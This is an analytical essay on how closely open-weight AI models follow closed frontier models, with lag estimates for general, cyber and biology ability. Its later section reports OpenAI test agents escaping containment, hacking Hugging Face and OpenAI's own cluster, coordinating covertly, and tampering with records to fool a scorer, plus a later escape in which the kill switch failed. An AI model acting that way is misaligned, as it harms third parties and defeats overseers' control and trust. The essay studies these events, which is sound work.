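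Kimi K3 may show that distillation can miss some of a model's capabilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of ordinary computer tasks, and Fable 5 scored 88.0. But on ExploitBench, K3 scored 32.2 while the leading American models averaged 76.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's classifiers blocked advanced hacking requests, so few such answers would have reached K3's training data. The scores would also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot did little training on exploits.

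A distilled model can still surpass its teacher on some tasks. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, the security researcher Noah Lebovic (2026) tested models on ten break-in scenarios based on non-public flaws, including one that allowed an account takeover at a large American bank. Lebovic reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, the model from which Z.ai had allegedly distilled it, and that a small Qwen model also outperformed Opus in some scenarios. A compressed version of the Qwen model runs on a laptop. The day before, a White House memorandum had stated that models built through distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

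Ten scenarios are a small sample, and newer American models still beat GLM-5.1. But the result is plausible, because a developer can first train the student on the teacher's answers and then train it further on tasks the developer chooses.

### Post-training

GLM-5.3 shows how much further training can improve an existing model. Z.ai credits all its gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model (the model produced by the general training run). GLM-5.3 got only modestly better at finding software flaws, and most of the improvement was in exploiting them. Z.ai says on *GLM-5.3*'s page that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it increased the amount of post-training.

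A developer can therefore reach a dangerous capability level without paying for a new general training run, and the result can come partly as a surprise. Anyone else with the weights of GLM-5.2, enough computing power and suitable training tasks could have tried something similar. Z.ai's statement rules out a better base model as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the model's own practice or from distillation, since a developer can use another model's answers during post-training.

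A wider comparison points the same way as the GLM-5.3 case. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so holding it fixed compares models whose base models are about equally good. At fixed perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's general capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved.

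The formula for falling compute captures this poorly. Developers publish little about how much compute they use in post-training, and Epoch AI says no available estimate fully includes it.

### Do modest models converge on the best?

If costs keep falling, small developers may eventually catch up with large ones. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a paper by MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, argues roughly this (summarised in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI*, 2026). It compares two developers that each start with $1,000 for training. One increases its budget 3.6-fold every year, while the "meek" one always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and methods.

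The gap between the two developers first widens and then narrows, because each further increase in compute improves a model's predictions by less. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of the remaining avoidable prediction error, and better chips and methods together quadruple the effective compute per dollar each year. If both developers start with 100 units of avoidable error, the gap peaks at about 24 units after three years. It falls to 10 units after ten years, even though the richer developer is then spending about 370,000 times as much as the other, and to about 4 units after fifteen.

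By contrast, Pilz, Heim and Brown expect leaders to keep their advantage unless performance reaches a ceiling or returns diminish quickly. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since a small gap in prediction error could still separate a model that can complete an attack from one that fails at the last step. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson accept that convergence might not happen in contests against an opponent, or if models learn skills beyond those of the humans whose text they imitate. Their argument concerns change over years, so it can't explain a lag of a few months.

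Other research, some of it by the same people, suggests that small developers do not get the full benefit of better methods. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide innovations into two kinds. Compute-independent ones improve efficiency by a similar factor at any scale. Compute-dependent ones help in large training runs but do little in small ones, or even make them less efficient. The researchers measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs for a given performance divided by the compute the new one needs.

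The researchers tested several innovations on small language models. Three compute-independent ones together gave a gain of 3.5. Their main example of a compute-dependent innovation was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They used published results to estimate its gain at 20 to 50. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary by one of the researchers, Josephson (2025) guesses that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

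Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. They then trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of prediction error to 29-fold at a lower one. Their largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so their figures for large models depend on extending the trend across five orders of magnitude.

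If they are right, k is higher for a company that trains large models than for an individual who trains small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented figures. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each word, might save about 10% in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient.

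The companies that now release the strongest open-weight models have enough compute to benefit from compute-dependent innovations. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, and V3 did at least as well as Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained in 30.8 million hours on better chips. Josephson notes that the most important innovations DeepSeek used were compute-dependent. DeepSeek had much less compute than the leaders, but enough for these innovations to help.

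An individual is much less able to train a follower from scratch. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, training an equivalent model would cost $1,000 after about eight years. If methods improved tenfold a year instead, it would take a little over four years. It would take longer if small training runs benefit less from better methods. Once a company publishes the weights of an equivalent model, an individual only has to download it.

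## How many months open models lag behind

Falling costs explain why other developers catch up, but not how long they take. Researchers measure this lag using test scores and release dates. They take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and calculate the time from the closed model's release to the open model's.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. AISI found that it did about as well on a set of short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February. The lag was 131 days, or a little over four months.

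### Lags, score gaps and the day of counting

The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's score, while the gap is the difference in scores on a given day. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated both for 3 December 2026, using an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a gap of 31 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so the open model was about three months behind.

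A new closed model can immediately widen the score gap. It doesn't change how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models, and the lag behind the new model stays unknown until an open-weight model matches it. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index he used, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody knew when an open model would match that. According to Raschka's dates, which come from a related index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, nearly five months after Fable 5's release.

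People trying to prepare want to know how long the newest capability will stay behind a developer's safeguards, but the measurements are of older capabilities that open models have already matched.

The lag also depends on which day you measure it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. An average over every day is therefore longer than an average over release days alone.

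A lag measured on the day an open model is released can also miss longer lags at lower scores. Suppose closed models reach a score of 50 in January and 60 in April, and open models jump from 40 to 60 in July. The open models reached 60 three months after the closed models, but they reached 50 six months after.

### Estimates of general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been three months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January 2023. In May 2026, it repeated the calculation for the first five months of that year and got four months. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The average gap between open and closed models on the index was about 7 points in the first period and 8 in the second. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight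 and a half months apart, so four months looks like a low estimate.

The estimated lag is low partly because of the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked back for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The index is uncertain, so they recalculated it many times from random resamples of the test scores. They treated the open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

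Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The uncertainty ranges around the two scores overlap almost completely, so the rule may well count the models as level even though Kimi K2.6 scored lower. The average lag grew from four months to six when the researchers required the open model to score higher.

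CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also arrives at six months. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025. To combine 15 benchmarks into one figure, it used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model succeeds is:

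pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points better would succeed at that task about 91% of the time.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But on a coding test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

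*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match the leading closed models from the start of each period. It uses different tests for different periods because developers eventually master any test, after which it no longer distinguishes between models. For reasoning models, catching up took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 in May 2025. For models that work as agents, open developers took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that the time to catch up halves with each period.

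There have been only three such periods, and the result depends heavily on which tests are used. On Raschka's index, the original R1 of January 2025 had already caught up after 130 days, half the 8.5 months given for the same starting point. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, the original R1 was still 12.1 points behind.

A comparison across 17 benchmarks points to the opposite trend, with the lag shortest around R1's release and growing since. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open model crossing a given score threshold, measured at a series of thresholds on each benchmark. In 2026, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

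The lags Raschka gives for individual releases are mostly shorter. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

A reasonable central estimate for mid-2026 is that open models lag by about six months in general ability. Epoch AI's stricter rule, CAISI's assessment and the GPT-5.2 comparison by Cloutier and colleagues all give that number. Estimates of two to four months mostly count from a model's release day on an index of public tests, or count a near match as catching up. Estimates of eight to ten months come from private tests, which may be closer to real work.

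### Estimates for cyberattacks

A general index mixes dangerous abilities with harmless ones, such as solving school mathematics problems. In a July 2026 study, AISI measured hacking ability separately, in two ways.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website, breaking cryptography, or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would typically need:

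- 18 tasks for someone with a technical background but little security experience;
- 25 for an apprentice with one to three years of experience;
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years;
- 8 for an expert with more than ten.

Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI chose the 70 tasks from a set of 96 to allow comparison with older models. When it used all 96 and raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the open models were still closest in performance to the same closed models.

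The second part used simulated networks such as "The Last Ones", where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on this test, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even when new.

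AISI puts less weight on the networks because it has only a few of them. It's also unclear from a stalled run whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters for misuse because an attacker could supervise the model to keep it on plan.

Combining the two parts, AISI reported that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The lag shortened even though closed models were improving quickly. However, the comparison includes only closed models from February 2026 or earlier, and AISI warned that the result does not predict how soon open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

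The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI compared costs using the prices that each developer advertises:

| Pair of models | 100-million-token run on a simulated network | Average cost of a narrow task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / GLM-5.2 | $85 / $46 | $15.17 / $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 / DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 / $1.19 | $12.50 / $0.28 |

At these prices, an attacker could buy about 45 solutions from V4-Pro for the price of one from Opus 4.5. On the networks, this comparison makes V4-Pro look better than it is, because its cheap runs got less far. AISI also ran the open models through other providers, whose prices may differ. Even so, a model that arrives five months later at a small fraction of the price could lead to more attacks than the original, because attackers can afford more failed attempts.

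CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, but well behind that of the best closed models. One test it used, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 flawed versions of the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, along with the patch for each flaw. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and scores points for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

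Two weeks after CAISI's report, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3. The model did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best closed models. None of its attacks on ExploitBench reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes gave no lag in months for Kimi K3. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack, allows a rough calculation. Mythos Preview, announced in early April, was the first model to finish it, and Kimi K3 finished it once in ten attempts. Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for 27 July, so the lag for finishing at least once was less than four months. The lag was still growing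 for finishing more often than not, which the two best closed models in the joint test did in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and for running any code on the target in ExploitBench, because Kimi K3 had done neither.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives a newer estimate, based on a version of Epoch AI's index that uses only cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the underlying scores. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Some scores come from only a few tests.

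Epoch AI's figure is higher than AISI's four to seven months because the two count from different dates. Epoch AI counted back from October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. Counted from August, the same scores give a lag of roughly four to five months, which is within AISI's range, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the lag grew over the summer.

The lag was similar in a different kind of test. According to 4o4-ai's summary of an issue of the newsletter *Import AI*, researchers worked with ten security professionals to rate hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. The best models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. GLM-5, an open-weight model from February, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models.

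### Biology

There is much less evidence on biological weapons. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence about the model's safeguards, not its ability.

General science tests suggest that open models are close behind, but these tests are a poor guide to whether a model could help someone carry out a dangerous experiment. The open model GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91%, to the nearest point, on GPQA, which covers biology, chemistry and physics. A test can hardly detect a lag when every leading model scores above 90%. On a set of science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 80%.

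The August 2025 test of practical laboratory knowledge is more directly relevant to the danger. gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on that test, which also suggests a short lag. But the result is more than a year old, and it compares scores on a single day, so it doesn't give the lag in months. The cyber estimates can't supply that figure, because AISI says its results support no conclusions about other capabilities.

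### Sources of error

Some sources of error make the measured lag too short. A developer can have a capability long before it releases a model, and researchers usually count from the release. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that Fable 5 was released 114 days after Mythos Preview finished training, assuming that the training ended in mid-February. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public test results, and notes that the leading companies do not always release their most capable ones. Open-weight developers also hold models back, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 for two weeks, so only the difference between their delay and the closed developers' delay adds to the lag.

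The right starting date for the lag depends on the danger. Customers can misuse a closed model only once they have access to it, so the release date suits that danger. An accident inside the company can happen as soon as the model exists. Defenders gain time from the day they get access. Mythos Preview's partners got access in April, well before most people could use a comparable model from Anthropic.

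Open-weight developers may also tune their models to public tests. Cloutier and colleagues explain that a developer can do this by building practice tasks that closely resemble those in a test. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined measure, but they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic builds around it.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 was 12 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and 19 points behind on CAISI's private test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. This is weak evidence because there are only two tests and the private one is also harder. The 17-benchmark comparison is stronger evidence because it covers many more tests, and its lags were almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

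Even that difference could partly result from how the models are hosted. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often use another hosting company instead of a Chinese developer's own service. If that company configures the model badly, the model can perform worse than it should, which makes the lag look longer.

Other errors also make open models look worse than they are. Getting the best out of a model takes work on prompts, tools and settings, which researchers call elicitation. AISI did no special elicitation for the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. An attacker with the weights can go further than either institute did and train the model on hacking tasks. CAISI tested closed models with safeguards such as automatic blocking switched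 off, so its results for them are already near their best.

An open model tuned to public tests may be worse at unfamiliar work than its score suggests. If testers didn't draw out its full ability, it may still be better than its score suggests at the particular task that a determined attacker prepares it for.

A single average also hides large differences between abilities. GLM-5.2's lag ranges from 3.4 to 6.7 months, depending on the test:

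| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Public index of general ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| 70 narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Coding, research and office work by agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| 15 benchmarks across several subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

GLM-5.2 did relatively well on short tasks but relatively badly on long attacks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes AISI's results as a sign that open models can look strong but cope less well than closed ones with unfamiliar situations. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but other tests support the idea. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. The best closed models did well on clearly defined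 tasks like data analysis, but the open ones struggled even with those. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

For misuse, how far open models lag on each ability matters more than their average lag. An attacker who needs help with only one step may be able to use an open model after four months, while someone who wants a model to run the whole attack on its own may have to wait longer.

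### From open weights to a home computer

GLM-5.3 is too large for a personal computer, and some open models are even larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Forkast, 2026), almost four times as many as GLM-5.3. Even at two bits each, those parameters would take up 700 gigabytes, more than five times the memory of the largest MacBook Pro.

A capability therefore reaches home computers only when a much smaller model has it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems within a year. That year starts with the first closed model, so it includes the lag of the large open-weight models. If the large open model arrives after six months, a home user waits up to six more.

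This estimate is for general ability, and it predates the cyber capabilities of 2026. Small models lose some abilities more than others, as the distilled versions of R1 did on science questions, and it may be longer before they can carry out long attacks. The extra delay does little to stop a criminal group that can rent a server. It matters mainly for people who lack the money or skill to do that, and for those who want to avoid leaving records with a hosting company.

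### A year or two, or half a year

People had some reason to expect open models to take a year or two to catch up. If training costs fell at the older estimated rate, a follower with a tenth of the first model's compute would need about two years. Early experience also matched that expectation. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, until Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT appeared.

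Recent estimates of the lag for large open-weight models are far shorter. Most are between two and seven months, and even those from private tests are only eight to ten. Models that can run on a home computer now lag by about a year.

For the question of which model carries most of the risk, the exact number of months matters less than one might expect. The worked example of misuse assumed a lag of six months, during which attackers succeeded ten times a month with the first model, followed by 960 successes with open-weight models. Changing only the lag gives:

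| Lag | Successes with the first model | First model's share of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 3% |
| 6 months | 60 | 6% |
| 10 months | 100 | 9% |
| 24 months | 240 | 20% |

The first model's share stays below a tenth across all recent estimates of the lag. Even under the older assumption of a two-year lag, it would reach only a fifth, because in this example the first model's safeguards stop most attempts during the lag. The lag has a larger effect on how much defenders can finish before the safeguards stop mattering. A company that needs five months to update its systems would be ready in time with a six-month lag but two months late with a three-month lag.

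## The argument that the first model is the main danger

People who consider the first model the main danger are mostly worried about harms other than the misuse counted in the worked example. Their argument has five premises:

1. Nobody yet knows what the first model can do, so the surprises happen there.
2. A model can cause some harms without any release, during training, testing or internal use.
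3. The first developer gains a strategic advantage, including faster AI research.
4. The first model's weights are the ones most worth stealing.
5. Some harms are permanent, so once the first model has caused them, later models add nothing.

### What nobody knows about a new model

A developer that reaches a capability level first has no earlier model to learn from. OpenAI faced this problem with Astra, a model it was preparing for release. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in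 *Path to Astra*. For more than three weeks, staff had to work with the model without knowing whether it had this ability.

A later model can also surprise its developer, as GLM-5.3 surprised Z.ai, but that surprise was mainly about when the capability arrived. Z.ai already knew from Mythos Preview that such a capability was possible, and it could use existing tests to look for it.

The first model is a better guide to what later models can do than to how they will behave. Two models can be equally good at hacking but differ in how readily they break rules, because their developers trained them differently. Knowing what the first model can do therefore removes only some of the uncertainty about later ones.

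### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models did real damage to another company during a test. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent (a model working on its own with software tools) must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

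OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. From 8 July, agents got onto the internet and left each other messages on a shared internal service. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. On 19 July, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert that day led staff to the cause, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day.

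Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

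Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw in the target program gave them no way in. They had still worked out how to produce the hidden text, but they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

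The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in anyway, though some refused. Working together, the agents also reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran, so testing one agent at a time would have missed what they could do as a group.

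OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators wrote that any unmarked removals did not matter to their conclusions. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and the agents were often unreliable.

### What it cost and what changed

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, including access credentials, on OpenAI's own systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had also hacked four other services. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

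OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights. It also stopped its leading models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. Later it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tests in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing as the work it covers.

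These measures did not prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September and that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had also acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer.

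The second pause ended on 1 October. Later that month, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The company also had its strongest models attack the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists new routes to the internet among the weaknesses they found. By November, OpenAI could stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

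Everyday use by staff carries a similar risk on a smaller scale. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model that probed other employees' machines without a sound reason but did not get in. OpenAI later restored limited staff access to the model with new controls and said it had seen no serious circumvention since.

Rules that apply only after a model's release can miss harm it causes before then. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model, even though it carried out most of the breach.

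### The same accident at a follower's developer

The break-in proves that a model can do harm before release, but it doesn't prove that this danger is limited to the first model to reach a capability level. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Mythos Preview had finished a full simulated network attack three months earlier. OpenAI blamed the incident partly on its own mistakes. It had given agents impossible tasks, sometimes rewarded them in training for breaking out of their environment, and failed to run its monitoring on these tests.

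Another developer could make the same mistakes. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

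A follower's developer may also have weaker containment. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the weights, so they have to build protections like these themselves or do without.

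One reply is that later developers can learn from the first developer's accidents, since OpenAI published its findings and reported the flaw in the shared service to the company that makes it. Another is that an accident of this size takes a lot of computing. Most of the activity came from agents that used very large amounts of computing for reasoning, and few people who download a model could afford to run hundreds of such agents at once.

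Even if developers learn from earlier models and make each later model safer than the first, the later models together may pose more risk if there are many of them. Suppose the first developer has a 10% chance of a serious accident, and each later developer learns enough to cut its own chance to 2%. If the accidents are independent, six later developers together have an 11% chance of at least one, and ten have an 18% chance.

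### Accidents as warnings

Early accidents could lower the total risk. The break-in did limited damage, and it prompted a leading developer to improve its containment before its models became more capable. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". If a new capability has to cause an accident, it may be best for it to happen at a large company that can investigate and publish the results.

A warning helps only if people act on it, and OpenAI missed several before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The shared service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI restarted the tests three days later, before the managers responsible understood that agents had been using the service to communicate.

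Future accidents may be harder to detect. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful tampering, all of it on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and they showed no interest in altering their written reasoning. Investigators would have much less evidence if a model disguised its reasoning as well. Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning and "might be the last one we get".

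### The advantage of being first

The first developer of a very capable AI could gain power over everyone else, even if the model does exactly what its developer wants. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of military advantage that AI might give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals by conventional means, such as a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear even those, perhaps because its AI could locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher.

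People who make this argument expect the greatest advantage to come from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, because it could speed up every kind of military research. AI research could speed up too, which would change how much a lead of a few months matters.

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. In the six months before the rival's AI reaches that level, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The rival's research then doubles in speed too, so it stays six months behind, but it now takes twice as much progress to close that gap. If research kept getting faster, the same lag in months would mean an ever larger difference in ability.

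This assumes that the rival follows the same path at the same speed, but a rival that found a better method or spent more could overtake the leader. Recent leads have also been short. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" within weeks of Mythos Preview, which is very little time to turn a better model into new weapons or political control.

If another developer took the lead, the power would pass to it, so this danger would still come mainly from the leader and not from cheap followers. Having several developers stay level would reduce the danger more, because none of them could dominate the others. Open-weight followers might also reduce it by giving many more people access to similar abilities.

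Close competition creates a separate danger. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it gain a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The threat of sabotage might deter a state from seeking dominance, but it could also start a conflict before anyone had built the AI in question. The first model could therefore be dangerous even if its developer never gained a decisive lead.

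No state has yet gained this kind of power from AI, so the argument depends on historical comparisons and assumptions about future technology. It is a reason to worry about whoever is ahead, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the harm is.

### Theft

Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could get around its safeguards months before an open-weight model offered the same abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to prioritize protecting the weights of the most advanced models. They consider insiders, who already have access, harder to deal with than known software flaws.

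In the worked example of misuse, attackers using the first model through its developer's service succeed 60 times in six months. If one criminal group stole the weights after the first month and made 100 attempts a month without safeguards, 20% would succeed. That is 100 successes over the remaining five months, so this one group would do more damage than all the attackers using the developer's service.

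In the July incident, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, which gives some reason to doubt that leading companies can protect their weights. OpenAI has since tightened access to model weights. The leak of Meta's Llama model is weaker evidence, because Meta was already sharing those weights with researchers.

But stolen weights lose much of their value once an open-weight model can do the same things, and open-weight models have recently taken only months to catch up. If a second company matches the first model within weeks, a thief can also steal from whichever company has weaker security, so protecting only the first model would achieve little.

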